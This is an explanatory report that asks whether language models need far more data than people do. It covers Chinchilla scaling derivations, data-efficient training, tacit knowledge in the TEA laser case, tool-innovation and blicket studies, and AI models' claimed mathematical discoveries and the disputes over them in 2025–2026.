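1. Training compute is about 6ND, so with a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. At the best balance, a small shift either way makes no difference to the loss. This requires a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.
2. The cost of limited size is therefore b/a times the cost of limited data, and the two costs together equal (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
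3. With infinitely many parameters, the cost of limited size disappears. The developer can then reduce the data to a smaller amount, D′, until the cost of limited data alone equals the old total: B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
4. Rearranging gives D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

The constants A, B and E cancel out. With the Chinchilla exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the result is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. If V4-Pro had been infinitely large and needed 8.5 times less data, it would still have trained on about 19,000 times as many tokens as Patel's young adult.

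Later research has changed the exponents. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from a published chart and found that the software Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit the formula had stopped too early. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) questioned the formula's assumption that the benefits of size and data are independent. In its data, increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would predict, so the researchers raised the sum of the formula's size and data terms to a power. That power cancels out in the derivation above, but the exponents are different.

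| Fit | a | b | Data saved by an infinitely large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, original formula, public runs | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
| Videau and colleagues, original formula, their own runs | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, new formula, public runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
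| Videau and colleagues, new formula, their own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

None of these fits gives a saving close to a thousandfold, so Patel is right that the exact constants don't matter much. His choice to start from a model with the best balance of size and data matters more. Developers often train small models on far more data than that balance requires, because small models are cheaper to run. With the exponents and constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, an infinitely large model could use about 170 times less data and still match a model of 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens. For Llama 3.1-405B, which is closer to the best balance, the saving is only 11-fold.

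This could explain part of the gap in driving. The network that steers a car has to fit on the car's computer. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. A brain has at least 3,000 times that many synapses. The language formula may not apply to driving, but a smaller network probably also needs more experience to drive equally well.

Patel's calculation also applies the formula far outside the range of any training run. A brain has about 500,000 synapses for every token a person takes in by adulthood, whereas the best balance for a language model is around 20 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with very little data for the size of the model, because the formula fitted them badly. Fits also depend on which combinations of size and data the researchers tried. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling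 Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports values of A of 239 and 4.26 million for the same collection of text, depending on the combinations. A formula this sensitive can't reliably predict how a brain-sized model would learn from a child's experience.

Equal loss doesn't mean equal ability, either. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, appears to predict the next token better than people do, but it reasons far worse. The factor of 8.5 is the saving for a model that has to predict text equally well. Nobody knows how much data a model would need if it only had to reason as well as a person.

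### Training on as much text as a person

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model reads each token once and that developers train it in the usual way. Researchers with little data can have the model read it repeatedly and can change the training method. The second reading of a text is worth almost as much as new text, but later readings help less and eventually do harm, because the model starts to fit accidental details of its training text (overfitting). Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models and found that this harm grows with the size of the model and shrinks with the amount of distinct text. Strong weight decay, which keeps pulling parameters towards zero during training, reduced the harm by about 70%.

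Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, which is also Patel's figure for a person by adulthood, and set no limit on computation. With the usual weight decay, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. With up to 30 times as much weight decay, larger models kept improving. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. Extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models, they estimated that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match their performance.

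Specialised text allowed a larger saving. When they continued training existing models on mathematics, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual one did with 73 billion, a saving they put at 17.5 times. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) also reports a tenfold saving when training on 100 million tokens, using models with 18 billion parameters in total.

These results show that some of the gap comes from how developers choose to train models, since their usual methods save computation rather than data. But multiplying the 5.17-fold saving by the earlier 8.5 would give only a 44-fold saving, and nobody has shown that the two combine this way.

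The BabyLM Challenge has tested language models trained on human-scale amounts of text since 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth contest, which keeps the limits of 100 million and 10 million words and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), entrants can go through the text ten times and use as much computation as they like. In the 2025 contest, the 10-million-word entry that did best on ordinary language tasks learned by filling in hidden words, and its makers changed how they hid words during training.

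Entrants have also tried training models on easy text before hard text, but this has helped little. The organisers increased the share of child-oriented text from 39% in the first year to 70% in the second.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes a competition based on particular tests of grammar. A good score shows that 100 million words contain enough information for a network to learn much of a language's grammar, but not that the network could learn a new board game. In 2023, Frank thought that models trained on human amounts of language could at best produce incoherent text and could not learn from examples in a prompt. Kim and colleagues' models, trained on a similar amount, did improve on simple science questions, but this is still far short of what a twelve-year-old can do.

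### A hypothesis about very large networks

The essayist Gwern Branwen proposes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that brains and current models involve opposite trade-offs. A model is small relative to the amount it reads, so it learns efficient shortcuts and memorises whole passages, but makes strange mistakes on unfamiliar problems. A brain is enormous relative to the amount it takes in, and it changes a lot with each experience. It remembers little word for word, so it may have to find the underlying rule.

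The idea comes partly from an effect called grokking. A small network trained on arithmetic first memorises its examples and fails on new ones. If training continues long enough, the network sometimes switches to a general method and solves new problems. Gwern also points to people such as Kim Peek, who could recite books from an early age but struggled to explain common proverbs.

Nobody has tested this in a large language model. Grokking is best known from tiny networks and artificial problems, and a few people with extraordinary memories can't show how brains learn in general. The experiment is feasible, though. Gwern suggests training a model of up to 100 trillion parameters or more on about 100 million words. By the six-FLOP rule, one pass at 100 trillion parameters would take 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and a thousand passes would take less than a sixth of Grok 4's training compute. The hard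 part would be finding settings that work, and the model might look like a failure for most of its training. Kim and colleagues found that large models can keep improving on little data with enough weight decay, which gives Gwern's idea some support, but their models were at least 70,000 times smaller.

### Practising without new data

People can also learn by imagining what would happen. Someone planning to move a sofa can work out, without trying every angle, that it won't fit through the door. The equivalent in AI is model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict the results of its actions, then practises on its own predictions. Language models mostly learn from real attempts, and some researchers think the lack of this method explains much of the remaining gap.

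EfficientZero V2, a program that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learned each of 26 Atari games from about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its median score was 1.29. It beat the human score in 15 of the games, often easily. In Demon Attack, it scored about 23,000 against the human's 2,000. But in Private Eye, where rewards are rare and a player has to explore for a long time, it scored 100 against the human's nearly 70,000.

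The program started without a person's knowledge of the world and still learned many fast-reaction games from about as much play as a person gets. This makes it hard to argue that artificial networks always need thousands of times more data than people do. It failed mostly in games that reward exploration and planning, where it helps to already know what doors and keys are for.

In 2025, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the real game during training. It did better than earlier programs that had used 100 times as much data. The same approach may be much harder to use in law or medicine, because a program can practise on its own predictions of how a court or a patient will respond only if those predictions are good.

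Imagined practice, repeated reading and groups of models all need computation, and people may also use extra computation to learn from limited data. At the central estimate, a brain performs about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP in its first eighteen years, or 2.8 × 10^15 for each of Patel's 200 million tokens. Llama 3.1-405B used 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token in training, less than a thousandth as much. The comparison is crude because a brain also has to see, move and keep its balance. But a learner that uses a thousand times as much computation on each token ought to learn more from it.

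### When one training run serves everyone

Needing a lot of data is less of a problem for a model than for a person. If programmers had to read every public file on GitHub before they could work, they would spend decades reading and nobody would hire them. Patel accepts that the amount of data doesn't matter for an AI company, which can train a model on it in months and then spread the cost over billions of sessions.

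Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million, which comes to 49 cents per use over a billion uses. The computation can be divided in the same way. At the central estimate, training Grok 4 took about as much computation as 500 human brains do in a lifetime. If copies of a model like it could do the work of 500 people, the training would come to one lifetime of computation per worker, and if they could do the work of a million, it would come to a two-thousandth of a lifetime. Running the copies takes extra energy, but people also use energy while they work.

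The same reasoning applies to a single topic. A model the size of Llama 3.1-405B can train on 15,000 passages about logarithms with the computation a pupil's brain uses in ten hours of lessons. If the model needs a thousand passages where the pupil needs five, it learns less from each passage but still uses less computation to learn the topic than the pupil does in those lessons.

A model's need for more data doesn't cancel its advantage in subjects that many people have written about, but it does where too little text exists to train on. A new employee can learn a small firm's filing system from one conversation and still know it a month later. A model can follow the system while the instructions are in its prompt, but training it to remember them might take many examples that nobody has written. If the firm changes the system every few months, retraining may never be worth the effort.

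The need for data may also limit how much better models can become. According to Kim and colleagues, text on the web grows by about 3% each year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. Developers who run short of new text will have a stronger reason to use the data-saving methods they have mostly been able to ignore.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that shortages of data would slow but not stop a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI. In its scenario, AI systems first become as good as people at AI research and only later master thousands of other fields, using data from each. Patel thinks the leading companies are planning on something similar, with automated researchers working out how to learn from less data. He leaves open whether models that can't yet do this could discover how. He would bet that demand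 for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, partly because their work often involves problems unlike those in the training data.

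## What does a model miss by learning from records?

Claim 2 assumes that humanity's records contain what people know, but some knowledge is never recorded. New employees at a small firm, for example, may learn its filing system by asking a colleague. The chemist Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for skill and judgement that people cannot fully put into words, and said that we know more than we can tell. In one of his examples, a cyclist who starts to tip over steers into the fall, along a curve that should be gentler the faster the bicycle is going. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

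### Seven laboratories and a laser

In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory built a new kind of gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser, and kept it secret for two years. The laser needs an electric current to spread evenly through the gas, where it would normally form a spark. It was small and fairly cheap, at £500 to £2,000 for the equipment. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

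In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that several of the people he spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with access to unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from people who already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff who moved between laboratories.

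Physics Today's *Q&A* with Collins gives an example of what a visitor could learn. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. The circuit diagram correctly showed which parts to connect, but not how far apart they should be, so someone working from it would naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The wire between the two parts was then too long, and its inductance, which slows sudden changes in current, stopped the laser from working.

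Scientists also left things out on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Another scientist described telling visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins suspected that an unwritten etiquette let visitors remember what they saw but not photograph it.

Failures were even less likely to be published. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up. Another tried to machine electrodes to a precise mathematical curve and found it impossible. A second British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly into shape and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that sharing this information could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

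But learning in person was unreliable too. Visitors often went home, failed and had to come back or telephone. Their hosts couldn't tell them everything that mattered because they didn't know all of it themselves. One researcher had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. Henrich's equation describes this imperfect copying, which limits how much of an expert's skill any apprentice receives.

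Fuller records might also have helped. A photograph would have shown where the capacitor went. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) studied a Russian measurement of how long sapphire crystals keep vibrating, which others took about twenty years to repeat. He suggested that a small addition to experimental reports could make such results easier to reproduce. An unusually detailed article on the TEA laser, with scale drawings and part numbers, did eventually appear, but one American team still phoned its authors before building from it.

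### Knowledge that people show without stating

Collins thought all knowledge is partly tacit, even algebra. Nobody could list every rule for using the letter *x*. It can stand for anything, but it must keep the same meaning throughout an equation, whether it is written in chalk or ink. Pupils pick up these rules by working through examples.

Language models pick it up too, because text is full of correctly used *x*'s. They also learn to write grammatical English, although most English speakers can't explain its grammar. A model can therefore learn something nobody has stated if people's use of it leaves enough traces in the record. A circuit diagram didn't show the distance between the capacitor and the electrode, so a model couldn't learn that distance from circuit diagrams, however many it trained on.

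Social conventions fall somewhere in between. In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (reviewed in Taber, 2013), Collins argues that an important form of tacit knowledge belongs to society as a whole, and that individuals draw on it. He thinks this is why people can adapt their behavior to the social context and machines can't. Today's language models weaken that argument, since they can usually tell a joke from a threat or write a suitably formal letter of condolence. But conventions change after a model's training ends, and those of communities that write little down are harder for a model to learn.

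Claim 2 compares a model with one person, and one person also lacks nearly all of humanity's tacit knowledge. Hardly anyone could build a TEA laser in 1971, and a lawyer doesn't have a midwife's judgement. A model may still know more overall than any individual, yet lack the tacit knowledge each person needs for their own job.

### Passing on what people have found

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), the political scientist Farrell, the psychologist Gopnik and two colleagues argue that it is a mistake to compare a large model with a mind at all. They class models with writing, print, libraries and markets, which help people use what others have found out. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is getting help from thousands of earlier applicants.

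Farrell and colleagues compare a model to a price. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, so that nobody has to understand the whole economy. These summaries are useful, but they omit details that can matter. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market. A model likewise compresses its training data, and they expect it to be least accurate in situations that are rare in those data. Li's test of obscure facts supports this.

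People, in contrast, can act on the world, notice when they are wrong and revise their beliefs. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do this, but in March 2025 they thought existing systems were very far from it. Developers such as xAI have since made much more use of reinforcement learning, which lets a model try things and learn from the results. The term "cultural technology" therefore describes pretraining better than it describes everything developers now do. Farrell and one of those colleagues, Shalizi, later repeated in *AI as Social Technology* that it is a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

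Their view supports much of Claim 2, which describes a model as a technology for passing on human discoveries. Their view also implies that a model depends on people to supply those discoveries.

*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) is about this dependence. The "bitter lesson" is the AI researcher Rich Sutton's claim that methods relying on more computation eventually beat those in which researchers build in their own knowledge. People often cite language models as proof. Rogers replies that human knowledge entered these models through the training data. A chess program can generate as many games as needed by playing itself, but somebody has to write a text before a language model can learn from it. Sutton himself said in 2025 that language models are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge.

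Developers can use one model to write training text for another, but Rogers argues that this improves form, not content. A model can produce thousands of summaries to show what a summary looks like, but the facts in them still have to come from people. The claim would be too strong for arithmetic or computer code, where a program can generate new problems and check the answers, so Rogers limits it to subjects in which human knowledge is a big part of what the model has to learn. More computation in those subjects won't recover knowledge that people never recorded.

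A later result has weakened one of Rogers's examples. OpenAI had exclusive access to problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, when it reported its results, and Rogers takes this as a sign that data from the task itself matters most. But she also notes that Google's Gemini 3 later did better without privileged access, though she is wary of accepting any score for a closed system.

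### Teapots and wigs

If models only pass on what people have written, they should do badly when a problem calls for an unusual use of a familiar object. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, asked children, adults and models to choose a substitute for a missing tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, they could choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but only the teapot has a round base to trace.

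Adults chose the useful object 95.7% of the time, children 85.2%, GPT-4 75.9% and the older GPT-3.5 58.9%. When asked which object went best with the usual tool, GPT-4 scored 83.3% and people 84.9%. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from text may not be enough for inventing new uses for tools. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) object that the gap between adults and children was larger than the gap between children and GPT-4, yet nobody concluded that children struggle to innovate.

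Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new questions, each with two tempting wrong answers instead of one. When they told GPT-4o to assess each object before choosing, it scored 85%, less than one percentage point below the average adult. Asked what to use to sweep a floor without a broom, GPT-4o always chose the wig, explaining that its strands could act like bristles, while GPT-3.5 never did. A second experiment with nine options per question was harder for everyone. Adults scored 79%, and GPT-4o scored 71% without being told to assess each object.

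Both GPT models did badly on a question about how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. 80% of adults correctly chose a ruler, while the models usually chose a peeler, on the grounds that a ruler wasn't sharp enough. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may be difficult to know a ruler would work without having handled such objects. If so, this is a good example of knowledge missing from text, but it is only one question out of 20, and GPT-4o is now more than two years old.

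### Finding the rule of a machine

Yiu and colleagues also reported that the models of 2023 were worse than children at discovering causes. They tested this with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are on it. Sometimes any one blicket is enough, and sometimes all of them must be on the machine at once. Earlier studies had found that preschool children readily accept an "all of them" rule when the evidence supports it, whereas adults tend to assume that one is enough.

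Later models seemed to share the adults' bias. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes research from 2025 in which language models reliably found the "any one" rules but failed on the "all of them" rules. The models may have learned this bias from text, since adults wrote most of it, but nobody has shown this.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, ran a new version with 306 adults and six models. There were four objects, which could be put on the machine in any combination. Any set of objects might be the active ones, under either rule, so there were 2^4 × 2 = 32 possible explanations. The researchers measured what each test revealed as

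information gained = log₂(explanations left before the test ÷ explanations left after it)

Suppose a player tries one object alone. If the machine lights up, only 9 of the 32 explanations remain, a gain of 1.8 bits. If it stays dark, 23 remain, a gain of less than half a bit. When the machine needs two objects together, every test of a single object leaves it dark, so the player learns slowly until they test combinations.

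The table shows how often players who chose their own tests found both the right objects and the right rule.

| Player | Machine needs both objects | Either object is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
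| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, did better than the average adult with both rules. When it solved the harder version, it used about 10 tests, compared with 11 for successful adults. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally fell short of the "top" adults, but the team had picked those adults for their perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them.

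The evidence for GPT-5 has limits too. Its 24 trials with each rule were six puzzles, each tried four times. GPT-5 may also have trained on similar puzzles, because blicket puzzles are now common enough to appear in *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of exercises for reinforcement learning. Samiei and colleagues renamed the blickets "nexioms" to make the task less familiar, but kept its structure. They tested no children, so their study doesn't show whether a four-year-old would still beat a recent model. It does show that the failures of 2023 were not a permanent limit of systems trained mainly on text.

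The same study tested what people lose by learning from a record. Some of the adults only watched another player's tests and results. With the harder rule, they identified the right objects 45% of the time, compared with 69% for the players they watched, although both had seen the same evidence. Watchers can't choose a test to settle whatever they are unsure about, as players can. Neither can a model in pretraining, since it can't ask the scientists whose papers it reads to run one more test. But a model can read about far more experiments than any person could run.

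### Paying people to show what they know

When there are few records of a kind of work, developers can pay people to create more. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes job listings from Mercor and Surge, companies that recruit experts to produce training data. The listings are for lawyers to write realistic reports on company mergers, management consultants to write market research, and specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. The experts complete example tasks, explain their reasoning and write the criteria for grading a model's attempts.

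Patel says, without giving a source, that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts and that the industry earns billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions. If an hour of expert work costs $100, each billion dollars would buy 10 million hours, or a year of full-time work from 5,000 people. That is a lot of teaching, but the teachers would be a tiny fraction of the people who use such skills every day. Developers also employ people to rate models' answers, and Farrell and colleagues put the number of raters in the tens of thousands.

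Ratings can capture judgement that an expert can't explain. A good editor may know at once which of two paragraphs is better but struggle to say why. With enough of these choices, a developer can train a model to write more of what editors prefer, without anyone stating the rule. Marking criteria and explanations are more limited, because they contain only what the expert can put into words.

Knowledge that gives its owner an advantage is less likely to be for sale. The laser laboratories withheld details because they were competing with one another, and a company has the same reason not to sell the methods that make it more efficient than its rivals. An expert who knows those methods may not be free to share them either.

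### Robots as the test case

Records probably help least with physical skill. A video of a potter shows where her hands are but not how hard they press on the clay. Developers therefore also collect demonstrations in which people operate a robot by remote control, because these record the movements the robot itself has to make.

The millions of hours of demonstrations that Patel mentions still haven't been enough for open-ended work. If a manual worker spends 80,000 hours on the job over forty years, each million hours equals about twelve careers, which is far more instruction than any apprentice needs.

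The same robot arm does more when a person controls it, so the hardware can't be the whole problem. The operator has a lifetime of experience handling objects, and nobody recorded most of it. Better hardware would probably still help, because a robot with a poor sense of touch is harder for either a person or a model to control.

Robots' slow progress doesn't prove that records can't teach physical skill, because developers have recorded so little of it. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person would need about 13 billion hours to take in as much language as DeepSeek V4-Pro's training data contains, thousands of times more than a few million hours of robot demonstrations. People wrote most of that text for their own purposes and put it online, but no similar archive exists of what they do with their hands.

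More demonstrations may therefore narrow the gap. Developers would have to pay people to produce most of them, or let robots practise and learn from their own mistakes. If robots still can't clear up an unfamiliar kitchen after billions of hours of demonstrations, that will greatly strengthen the case that manual skill depends on something recordings leave out.

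## Can a model that has learned from everyone add to what is known?

A model that takes in more of humanity's records than any person could ought to find connections that people have missed. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question*, Dwarkesh Patel asked a scientist why models had not made a single discovery this way. Patel said that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and that this points to a cure.

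The economist Alex Tabarrok, who posted the exchange, had joked in 2023 that models had probably made discoveries and people just hadn't asked for them. He later thought this was less clear, and wrote that Patel had received no good answers.

### Why knowing a lot may not be enough

In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern Branwen points to two things that human researchers do and most models don't. People keep learning as they work, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Gwern compares this to amnesia, and knows of nobody who made a major discovery while unable to form new memories. People also keep thinking when they have no task, and may solve an old problem while on a walk, but a model computes only when prompted.

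Gwern suggests giving models something like daydreaming:

1. A program picks two pieces of knowledge from a store at random.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. A second model, the critic, judges whether the result is new, coherent and useful.
4. The program adds the best results to the store, where later searches can combine them with something else.

Most pairs would produce no useful insight. Gwern guesses that this search might make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use, and few customers would pay that much for an occasional insight.

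A modest version seems feasible for a large developer, though. A list of a million facts contains about 5 × 10^11 pairs. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, at two FLOP per parameter. Writing 1,000 tokens about every pair would therefore take 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% of Grok 4's training compute.

Sorting the results would be harder. Suppose one pair in a million leads to a good idea, and the critic accepts all of these but also one in a thousand of the bad ideas. The search would produce 500,000 good ideas and 500 million bad ones. If each idea is a possible drug, somebody has to test a thousand useless ones for each that works. On these made-up but not unreasonable numbers, models could have plenty of good ideas without anyone being able to find them.

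The "culture overhang" hypothesis gives a different reason. Over many generations, people have mostly kept the ideas that others could learn, pass on and combine. If AI models learn in a broadly similar way, they can absorb these ideas quickly too. But undiscovered ideas haven't gone through this selection. The hypothesis therefore predicts fast progress up to the edge of human knowledge and the easy discoveries just beyond it, then slower progress, which might make it easier than expected for people to keep up.

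On the other hand, a learner that gets more out of the record than any person does might also find new ideas faster. A model may also do little with everything it has read until it reaches some threshold of ability, then suddenly become able to tell good ideas from bad ones and use all of it.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to test these predictions because a proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians meant, or whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

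Someone has to check whether a model's result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported that the solutions were already in published papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom had listed the problems as open on his website only because he didn't know of those papers. GPT-5's literature search was useful but added nothing to what was known.

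Other early results were real but small. In 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 math problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. The mathematicians chose the problems and worked out how to write better prompts.

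A much larger result came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's conjectures, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who was impressed by the result, had once tried to disprove the conjecture and failed. The model's 18-page proof relied on a deep earlier theorem that Lean's library didn't contain, so the Lean version had to prove that theorem too and ran to 1.2 million lines.

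This answers Patel's question for mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites the result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. The result also resembles the kind of discovery Patel asked for, since the model applied an established theorem to a problem that had been open for 80 years.

### How often models succeed

A few announced successes don't show how many problems a model tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI therefore asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He chose 68, about a tenth of the unsolved ones. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each got one attempt at every problem, with $300 of computation and 72 hours. They had no internet access, but they could search a collection of mathematics papers. A solution counted only if the model wrote it in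 Lean and it passed an automatic checker.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. People chose the problems and built the tools, but the model worked alone. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, which raised its total to five. It solved one of the five in all six attempts, for as little as $47, and each of two others in only one of three attempts.

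These figures give an unusually clear estimate of what discovery costs. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. If a laboratory reported only the cost of its successful attempts, discovery would look at least thirty times cheaper than it was.

The requirement to use Lean probably lowered the scores, because a model might find a proof and run out of money before translating it. Others soon solved more of the problems. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in a large release of papers that OpenAI produced with a newer model and much more effort.

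### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Almost all were by an unreleased model, which OpenAI had given about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing for about 9% of them. An average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

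It isn't clear how much people contributed. OpenAI says most results came from one fixed procedure, but the proof of a well-known claim about the Riemann zeta function did not, and a person edited that paper to make it readable. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the more specialised questions, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't reply when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model also did some of the asking that Tabarrok thought people had failed to do.

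About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Human readers have to check the rest, and OpenAI acknowledges that some may be wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on how to publish the papers. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the group has not endorsed the findings.

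Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

A correct proof can still be hard to learn from. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI junk and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those solved but couldn't understand the paper. Michael Douglas of Harvard was more positive, saying the release began a new era for mathematics.

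Knowledge usually takes longer to discover than to learn. Calculus, for example, took far longer to discover than a student now needs to learn it. In these papers the relation is reversed, because a model may find a proof in a few hours that takes experts months to understand. Until someone explains the proof well, other people can use the result but may learn little from the method.

### Credit and checking

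It can be hard to say what a model added, as several other claims show. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an early version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* said that none of these problems had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade. Experts who read the proofs told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

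This makes it harder to know how much of a discovery came from the model, though the two proofs still have value, since mathematicians build on recent papers all the time. "Nothing in math is totally without precedent," the mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American after an earlier test of AI proofs. Judging whether a proof is original can be harder than judging whether it is correct.

OpenAI's most famous claim, a solution to a case of the Navier-Stokes problem published in September, led to a more serious dispute. The problem concerns the equations for moving fluids and carries a $1 million prize. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were also working on the problem, alleged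 that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team then found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one. OpenAI says the model may have found two proofs.

The dispute could also affect what future models and people can learn from. The mathematician Terence Tao, in a comment quoted by Willison (2026), warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a huge AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, much as the laser laboratories did.

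At the end of October, OpenAI said its models had proved the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture is about turning a thin needle in as little space as possible, and people had proved it only up to three dimensions. OpenAI also claimed a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, is mathematically sound, but gave the 1,147 pages only to a committee of five physicists to check.

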